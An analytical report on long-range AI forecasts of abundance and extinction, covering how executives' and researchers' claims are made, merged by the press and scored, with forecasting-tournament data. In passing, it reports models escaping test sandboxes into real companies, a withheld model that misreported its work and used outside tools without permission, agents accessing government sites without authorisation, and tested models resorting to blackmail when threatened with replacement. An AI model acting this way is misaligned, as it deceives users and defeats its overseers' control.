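# Long-run forecasts of AI abundance and catastrophe: their credibility and their effect on policy

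## The claims, who makes them and the terms used

Long-run forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) fall into two broad kinds. An abundance forecast predicts very large gains in wealth, health or lifespan. A catastrophe forecast predicts, or warns of, mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Both are based on the premise that machines will surpass people at most intellectual work, and the same people often make both. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three leading AI developers, have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, as The Obsolete Newsletter documented in December 2024. All three companies also promise great benefits from AI.

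### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had worked for three years on pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of data, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the passage in full. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would end up cutting corners.

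Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people actually want.) He wrote of the danger, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* includes the rest of his post, which many reports left out. In it, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, and he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning the result. The figure was a personal estimate, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out, not a company forecast or a measurement.

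Within two days the press had combined the two statements. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's date and attributed the result to Coxon, who had given no number. Hubinger's ten years run to September 2036. If we assume, for illustration, that the chance is exactly 10% and falls evenly over the period, the yearly risk *h* satisfies (1 − *h*)^10 = 0.9. That makes *h* about 1.05% and the risk up to the end of 2029 roughly 3.4%, so the headline's figure is about three times what Hubinger's estimate would imply for that date. Hubinger didn't say how the risk spreads over the years, so a 2030 figure can't be derived from his post alone.

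Coxon's thread passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with the 6.1 million views of a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in May 2024, and observed that the size of an audience is no evidence for the claim. The claim was already familiar from a one-sentence statement published in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority alongside ...". Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, note that its signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The statement gives no date or probability, which helps explain how people with very different expectations could all sign it.

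### The forecasts of abundance

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made the oldest of the well-known abundance forecasts. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and, in 2045, the singularity, a point at which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. In 2024 he added that people could expect "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, after which each year of medical progress would add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy.

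Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the most detailed forecast. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he describes "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks at anything a person can do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" or take much longer. He forecasts that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, powerful AI would deliver the medical progress that would otherwise take biologists 50 to 100 years. He named this the "compressed 21st century" (passage reproduced in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024).

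Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major advance a year, usually a tool such as gene editing or genome sequencing. He thinks a much larger supply of talented researchers could raise that rate tenfold or more. Because cells grow at their own speed and clinical trials take time, he expects this to take years rather than the days some enthusiasts expect. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his boldest prediction, a human lifespan of 150, after which people "may be able to reach 'escape velocity'". He calls all of this educated guesswork.

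Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has been less precise about mechanism but readier to give dates. His post *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) called it "possible" that superintelligence would arrive "in a few thousand days". That is a wide range, since two thousand days from then is March 2030 and five thousand is mid-2038. He was more specific in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), writing that 2026 "will likely see" systems that can work out novel insights, that 2027 "may see" robots that can do tasks in the real world, and that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With those two and good governance, he wrote, "we can theoretically have anything else". He made solving the alignment problem the first step towards this, but did not say how long it would take.

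Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end all disease within a decade or so. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, told an investment forum in November 2025 that work would become optional in ten to twenty years. People can expect abundance from AI without expecting human-level machines soon. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in a 2023 interview quoted in The Obsolete Newsletter that AI could be bigger than the industrial revolution and bring abundance to all eight billion people. In the same interview, he said he was "not at all worried" about general AI arriving fast.

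Amodei has since written at equal length about the dangers. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) asks the reader to suppose that a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears in about 2027. A national security adviser would have to ask whether the country is hostile, whether terrorists could hire its citizens, whether a dictator or a company controls it, and what it would do to other economies even if it stayed peaceful. Amodei rejects the view that disaster is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", and thinks the odds of avoiding it are good if governments and companies act carefully. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, by which AI improves predictably as developers add computing power, continue for "only a year or two longer".

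### The vocabulary and where it slips

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Definitions vary, and Amodei dislikes the term so much that he coined his own. Superintelligence, which lies further off, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Bensinger and colleagues use a stricter definition that requires superiority in all capacities, including economic and military ones. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Because definitions differ, readers can learn little from a forecast of "AGI by 2030" unless its author says what would qualify.

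In its standard sense, "existential risk" covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting subjection to machines or to a tyrant who controls them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the short form "x-risk" only for extinction by AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, defined an existential risk in 2023 as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed", which humanity as a whole could survive. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, complained in September 2026 that people in the debate use the phrase for very different things. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but he takes AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, seriously. Some of those disasters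 would count as existential under Schmidt's definition, though none would under Gowers's.

The term p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster, is used just as loosely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists 10% to 20% for Hinton, up to 20% for Musk and 25% for Amodei. Amodei's figure is for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everyone dies. Hinton's figure also varies with the question. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as giving 10% for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, more than 50% for "the existential threat", with no period given.

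The wording of a survey question can also affect the forecasts people give. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe outcomes from AI, but 10% when the question specified loss of human control. The second number should be smaller, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome.

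A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and the useful ones give a probability for each date. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, not necessarily the one its author thinks most likely. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of runaway AI progress, is the best-known recent scenario.

### Four kinds of claim

A dated prediction gives an event and a time, and is wrong if the event does not happen when predicted. A probability states how likely an event is, and a single outcome cannot refute it unless the probability is 0% or 100%. A conditional warning describes a bad result that could follow if a condition is met, without predicting that it will be met. A scenario describes a chain of events that is claimed only to be coherent. Amodei's country of geniuses is a scenario because he wrote "suppose", so he will not have been wrong if 2027 passes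 without it.

Coxon's most quoted sentence mixes the types of claim. It gives a date, but only for something that other people believe "could" happen, so it would not be contradicted if everyone were still alive in 2031. A survey showing that most AI developers don't hold this belief would contradict it. The evidence that most of them do is weaker than the sentence suggests. Lambert thinks a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share Coxon's views, but doubts whether they are a majority.

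Altman's statement about 2026 is a prediction with a specific date, qualified by "likely". A year without any new insight from an AI system would have counted against it, but that did not happen. In September 2026, Lambert could point to OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Altman's prediction for 2027 will be harder to judge because robots already do tasks in the real world, such as in car factories, and he did not say which further tasks he had in mind.

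Survival to September 2036 would barely lower Hubinger's risk estimate of "greater than 10%". A person who puts the risk at 10% gives survival a 90% chance, while a sceptic at 0.1% gives it 99.9%, so survival favours the sceptic by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1. Evidence about the mechanism would be more informative and would come sooner. If AI-run research stalled, or if someone found an alignment method that kept working as models grew stronger, Hubinger would have to lower his estimate to be consistent with his stated reasons.

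The engineer Jake Gold wishes Hubinger had not put a percentage on existential risk from AI. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that lay readers mistake an alignment lead's percentage for an expert estimate, when nobody has observed an extinction by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic had earlier outbreaks to compare, while Hubinger has to rely on judgment. Gold is right about the missing data. He also grants that such numbers help people compare and update their beliefs, and a warning of "serious risk" with no figure could mean one chance in two or one in a thousand.

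Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in the week of Coxon's resignation, expects that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", they "will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". Bensinger and colleagues go further and call extinction the expected outcome of building it with anything like current methods. A superintelligence built with today's methods that stayed under human control would count against both claims, but nobody can observe this without first running the risk. If governments prevent anyone from building such a system, the warnings will not have been tested or shown wrong.

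### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics and, as Amodei reported in June, write most of the code at the major AI companies. He considers them good enough at finding security flaws to be strategically important to nations. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, is quoted by Nolan as saying that models from more than one developer have hacked their way out of closed environments and into real companies during tests. Lambert considers current models superhuman at mathematics and software engineering but still badly limited in intuition and creativity. Parts of what Amodei calls "powerful AI" therefore exist, and in June he estimated that the full list of capabilities was probably a year or two away. Developers have already built AI that produces new scientific insights and AI that speeds up AI research, both of which appear in the forecasts.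 The nearest disputed step is a generation of AI that builds the next one without human help. Amodei thought in January that this might be one or two years off, while Lambert expects human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities to limit the gains. A century of medical progress in a decade, lifespans of 150 years, optional work and human extinction are all well beyond that step, and what present systems can do doesn't show how likely any of them is.

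## How promises of abundance and warnings of extinction are argued together

People who forecast both plenty and disaster usually rely on a single argument, though few of them set it out in full:

1. AI will become extremely capable, probably soon.
2. Extreme capability can cure and enrich people on a vast scale, or kill them on a vast scale.
3. The stakes are therefore very high.
4. The speaker's plan for AI therefore deserves support.

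*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement that combines the two outcomes. The company wants AGI to be "an amplifier of humanity" while it navigates "massive risks". Amodei describes both outcomes using the same image of AI as millions of tireless geniuses. In his 2024 essay they compress a century of medical progress into a decade, and in his 2026 essay they are the population of a possibly hostile country. Anyone who expects AI to level off well short of that ability has reason to doubt both outcomes.

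News of AI progress can raise forecasts of both abundance and extinction without showing which is more likely. Let *c* be the chance that AI becomes extremely capable by some date, *a* the chance that it then ends most disease, and *b* the chance that it then kills everyone. The two forecasts are *c* × *a* and *c* × *b*. If impressive results raise *c* from 0.4 to 0.8 while *a* and *b* stay fixed, both forecasts double and the ratio between them stays the same. In practice the terms are linked, since a faster arrival would leave less time for safety work and might raise *b*. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, cautions against simply multiplying guessed probabilities for this reason. He also points out that a forecast of dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from a forecast that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat safeguards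 and that they will eliminate humanity, all by the same date. Each of those steps needs its own argument, as do the steps between building a capable AI and curing patients.

People who agree that AI could be enormously powerful propose incompatible plans for it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued in a 2023 manifesto for full speed, on the grounds that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argued in *Time* the same year for shutting AI development down. Amodei wants careful companies to stay at the frontier. Each plan depends on a further premise about who should build AI and how fast, because high stakes alone don't favour any of them.

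Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and concluded that both use a technique Barkett calls "implicit indispensability". Each author describes a future that humanity can't reach without companies like his own, but leaves that premise unstated. Neither discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice in about ten thousand words. The word "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company. Neither author raises the possibility of slower development, or of development by other institutions, so neither argues against it.

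Barkett finds three more habits in both essays. Altman and Amodei distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. They present AI as the next stage of history, as when Altman writes of "the path to the Intelligence Age", although particular companies and investors chose to build AI. They also mention risks only to absorb them into an optimistic conclusion. This last criticism fits Altman, who devotes about a sentence to risk, better than Amodei, who lengthened his forecast to allow for practical limits on research. Barkett read only these two essays and did not study whether they persuaded readers.

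### Authority, deadlines and races

Coxon's resignation thread contained the line "Do not underestimate the power of this technology", and much of its force came from his three years inside the companies. Davila Montenegro grants that insiders may see weaknesses and pressures that outsiders cannot inspect, but wants them to say whether they are reporting an experiment, extending a trend or giving a personal judgment. Coxon's job gave him direct knowledge of how companies behave under competition, but much less knowledge of how a superintelligence would behave, which nobody has observed. The science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists missed this distinction and assumed that "since these are the people making the technology, surely they know best" (Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*).

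Deadlines add urgency, but a forecast with a date can still be hard to check. Hassabis said in June 2025 that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030", but "begin to happen" doesn't specify what would have to occur that year for him to be right.

According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, Amodei thinks the responsible course is to "build the most powerful AI with strong guardrails before less careful competitors ...". This argument becomes stronger the more dangerous a careless company's AI would be, so a person can hold it sincerely while warning of extinction and building at full speed. But every company can regard the others as less careful, and if they all act on that belief, they all speed up. The argument is at least public now, so people can test its premises: that rivals would build the technology anyway, that the company making the argument is more careful, and that its presence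 at the frontier does not make the others go faster.

In the last pattern, someone other than the speaker usually turns a warning into a dated prediction. Coxon said that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Davila Montenegro worries about what happens when "a warning like this is repeated as a date". For example, the headline attributed to Coxon an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction by 2030. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, people who remember the headline will wrongly think he made that prediction.

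### Promises that attract money

The sociology of expectations, as Barkett describes it, offers a general explanation for why people building a technology talk this way. Their promises attract investors, talented staff and official approval, which make the promised result more likely. Early results then make the next, larger promise easier to believe. Belsunces Gonçalves reports that OpenAI secured a $10 billion partnership with Microsoft in January 2023, followed in April 2025 by a funding round of up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion, explicitly to pay for AGI research. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of AI executives' language, likewise concludes that presenting AI as both inevitable and universally enriching helps to justify immense investment.

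Unlike a meteorologist, who can't bring rain by predicting it, a chief executive who predicts superintelligence can use the prediction to raise money to attempt it. If the prediction comes true, the money will be part of the reason, though no amount of investment could build superintelligence if it were impossible.

Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI as a case of "deep hype", meaning exaggerated promises to transform civilisation that reach so far into an undefined future that nobody can verify them now. Hype about an ordinary product fades when the product disappoints, but deep hype can continue because AGI has no agreed definition, use, arrival date or business model, and its effects on government, jobs, war, ethics and human survival are just as unsettled. In this account, fear and hope both make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable, and both present the people building it as guardians of humanity.

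A theory that treats near and distant dates, promises and warnings, all as symptoms is hard to disprove, but some of its parts can be tested separately. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI "not technically feasible" and says that deep hype often proceeds "without delivering tangible progress". The first claim looks much less secure than it did in 2025, although no system yet meets every definition of AGI. The second no longer describes AI, given what current models can do in mathematics and programming.

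The paper also describes an "ever-receding technological horizon", which implies that arrival dates should slip as they approach, but its own examples suggest otherwise. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and in 2025 Hassabis gave 2030. Over those 14 years, the date slipped by two years and the wait shrank from 17 years to five. The comparison is rough because the forecasts came from two people and were worded differently.

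The claim about money is the strongest part of the theory. Evidence against it would have to show that investment tracks measured performance and revenue, and barely responds to what executives say about the far future. Belsunces Gonçalves works from public statements and does not attempt this comparison. One example in the paper suggests that the vagueness has limits. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. Belsunces Gonçalves takes this as a sign of financial speculation, which may be fair, but an accountant could also check whether the criterion had been met.

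### What speakers leave out and what listeners drop

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined the reasoning behind such claims on a larger scale, using transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast recorded between 2018 and March 2026. The podcast features long interviews, many with scientists and technology executives. Two language models separately broke each guest's remarks on AI risk into conclusions and premises, and a third merged the results. The models labelled every premise as a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief or a value judgment, and added unstated premises that a speaker's argument needed. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196.

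Of 1,943 conclusions, 76% rested on at least one unstated premise. Guests stated about 95% of their forecasts but left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated. A belief about who ought to build AI is partly a value judgment, so Altman and Amodei are not unusual in leaving theirs unstated.

Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for the root of each disagreement, a dispute that would remain even if the others were settled. Causal beliefs accounted for 40.1% of the roots, forecasts for 25.7%, and value judgments for only 11.1%. AI researcher Yann LeCun and computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun considers the danger overstated and expects capability to arrive gradually, with countermeasures developing alongside it, as they have for earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks permanent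 control of a superintelligence is impossible, compares guaranteed control to a perpetual motion machine, and stresses that extinction allows no second attempt.

The optimists in the sample reject different steps in the argument that AI could be catastrophic. Ten speakers saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and so rejected the premise on which the rest of the argument depends. Others accepted that AI may become very capable but argued that a designed machine would lack the drives that might lead it to harm people. New capability results bear directly on the first view but hardly at all on the second. One podcast host's guests are a narrow sample of opinion, and they may not say on air what convinced them.

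Listeners can also take in only part of the argument. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI and held 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. When interviewees discussed the morality of AI, they tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, not both. Anthis and colleagues suggest that when investors are told "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation", they may hear only "Superintelligence is coming" and decide to invest early. The paper's best-known example is Altman, who has described Yudkowsky, one of the most persistent advocates of slowing down, as critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

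Anthis and colleagues state that they did not measure whether such messages change how AI develops, and one founder's remark is no substitute for that measurement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes whether investment has grown alongside talk of extinction from whether the talk caused the growth. Investors have also seen working products and fast-growing sales, which could explain most of the investment even if the warnings had no effect. An experiment could settle part of the causal question by showing investors the same claims about capability with and without a warning of extinction, and comparing how much they would invest.

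### The charge that doom is a sales pitch

Some critics think the warnings appeal to investors. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, made this case a month after Coxon resigned. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering share sales that could value them at a trillion dollars, and a company at that price has to appear to be selling the most powerful technology in history. Serazio (2026) wrote in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that "if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Axios adds that describing AI as dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, an effective message for fundraising. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion.

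Safety announcements can also resemble product announcements. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* introduced Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own rules. According to OpenAI, the model, given suitable tools, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. This is both a warning and an impressive description of the product. Outsiders can test a claim about finding security flaws, unlike a claim about extinction.

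Ball thinks the industry has set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations no one else can understand, and that their supposed genius is then used to explain why the technology is so dangerous.

Serazio and Ball argue that even sincere warnings help to sell AI. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sell "intentional or not" and accepts that the risks can be real. Ball says that the technology companies "now seem to believe this myth themselves". People who defend the warnings by showing that the speakers are sincere are therefore answering an accusation of lying, which neither critic makes.

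The evidence against the cruder charge is fairly good. Ball himself notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length warning, in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings and had no AI company to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Davila Montenegro cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, many of whom gave meaningful probabilities to outcomes as bad as extinction. Coxon is a less clear example, because he gave up unvested Anthropic shares but kept his stake in OpenAI. Ball's own list makes it hard to accept his article's claim that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. It remains plausible that companies took over an existing story and benefited from it.

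Serazio's research on advertising also complicates his argument. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. If companies believed that the threat of extinction sold subscriptions, their advertising would be an obvious place to use it. Investors may respond differently from consumers, but warnings meant for investors also reach the public, and several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they fear a popular movement to ban the technology.

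Some companies have also held back their own work over safety concerns. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was also more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models a week before the announcement,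 after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation.

Zeff calls it rare for a major developer to drop a release over safety. The episode is good evidence that safety tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weak evidence that the company's leaders think AI might kill everyone, because worries about liability, customers and reputation would have led to the same decision. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, and the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a reputation for caution was useful. The wait for a later model was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

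### Motive and truth

Even if every one of these speakers had a financial motive, that would not show that AI is safe. A motive affects how much a listener can learn from a warning. For example, an executive whose warnings also help to raise money might warn of extinction with a probability of 90% if the risk were grave and 60% if it were slight. Hearing that warning should multiply a listener's odds that the risk is grave by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. A researcher who loses money by speaking might warn with a probability of 30% if the risk were grave and 5% if it were slight, which gives a factor of 6. A listener who initially put the probability of grave risk at 5% would move to about 7% after hearing the executive and to 24% after the researcher. An executive who would give the warning in either case provides no information, so the listener should stay at 5% rather than drop to zero.

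The invented figures also show why a sincere warning can still be weak evidence. If the researcher belongs to a circle of people who would have believed in the danger whether or not it was real, the two probabilities are close together and the factor falls back towards 1, however much the researcher gave up. Davila Montenegro advises editors to disclose a speaker's interests without treating them as proof that the warning is insincere.

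People who play down the danger also have interests that are a reason to discount their claims. Andreessen invests in technology companies. Jensen Huang, who says that American distrust of AI is helping China to pull ahead in innovation, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. People on every side of the dispute have interests, so exposing them can't settle it.

The credibility of an experiment depends less on the speaker's character if outsiders can repeat it. Davila Montenegro recounts that in June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models in simulated companies. Under some conditions, such as a threat to replace the model, models blackmailed people or leaked confidential information. Anthropic had deliberately restricted the harmless options, so the tests showed that such behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. The results are relevant to Yampolskiy's doubts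 about control whether or not Anthropic was also looking for investors, but they don't provide a probability of extinction.

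## How accurate long-range forecasts are, and what can be checked

A forecaster's track record, where one exists, is better evidence of accuracy than the forecaster's motives. Researchers assess a record by its calibration and its Brier score. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

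A forecaster can be well calibrated and still tell people very little. Suppose three of ten possible events happen. Someone who says 30% for all ten is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. A second forecaster says 80% for four of the events, three of which happen, and 10% for the other six, none of which happen. These forecasts are slightly miscalibrated, but they score (3 × 0.04 + 0.64 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.082 because they mostly separate the events that happen from those that don't.

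### Why old predictions are hard to mark

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy searched for a track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but could learn little from what it found. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 can be scored, but a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to judge because a chess computer might or might not count. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. For a 1967 prediction of the number of Americans aged 14 and over, the two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

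Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge, because being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence and a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Most exercises also lack a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, so easy predictions can look skillful. Hardly anyone planned to check the forecasts later, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. The exercises were not experiments, so they cannot show which methods improve accuracy, and their questions often differ from the ones people now care about. Several of these faults are still common, for example in Hassabis's forecast for 2030.

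*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a persistent tendency in early surveys for AI experts to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. If the predicted date moves back a year with every year that passes, it reflects what feels like a safe answer more than it reflects the technology.

### A test over 25 years

The best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from two surveys that began as a side project. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers after the last 25-year period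 ended in 2022.

On nuclear weapons, specialists were more accurate than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, which was not a statistically significant difference. A follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, gives the 25-year nuclear forecasts by country. Specialists on average gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71% to 75% chance of becoming nuclear powers, and non-specialists gave them 51% to 54%. All three went on to test weapons. Both groups were about evenly split on Iran, which had not declared itself a nuclear power by 2022.

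Accuracy depended less on how far ahead the forecasts looked than one might expect. On a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect sorting of events from non-events earns 1, the nuclear specialists' score fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, the non-specialists' from 0.93 to 0.89, and the score for border forecasts from 0.86 to 0.75. Tetlock and colleagues accept the explanation of one of their commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman, that specialists know the fairly well-defined set of things a state needs to build a bomb, whereas borders move for reasons that vary from place to place.

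Forecasts of AI capability may be closer to the nuclear case, since building a powerful AI also has known ingredients, such as chips, money and skilled staff. But there are no earlier cases to help forecast what a superintelligence would then do to people. Tetlock and colleagues also chose questions about things that change slowly but do sometimes change, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against drawing sweeping conclusions from small samples in a fairly calm period. Their forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers were zero. The coarse scale did little harm to the Brier scores, but it would be useless for forecasting extinction because it rounds 4% down to zero.

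The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 11% and the others 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. If one had occurred by 2007, the same forecasts would have given the specialists the worse score. When forecasters are judged on a single rare event, their reputation depends mostly on whether it happens.

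For possible cataclysms, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a disaster occurs, forecasts of 10% and 0.1% get similarly bad Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 2.3 and 6.9, so the forecaster who dismissed the disaster does much worse under the logarithmic rule.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

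From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, ran the largest forecasting contest on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who had a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made individual forecasts, then revised them over several stages of team discussion, and could win prizes for well-argued explanations.

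The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for questions beyond 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions earned the most. Participants who predicted others' answers well tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, warns against reading too much into that, because superforecasters scored higher by being better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

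The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These were the median forecasts for AI as the cause:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
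| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of this. Hadshar reports that a survey after the tournament asked participants for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' was still six times as high. Much of the argument was about how an AI could kill everyone. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. Others replied that an AI might have many methods to choose from and need to succeed only once.

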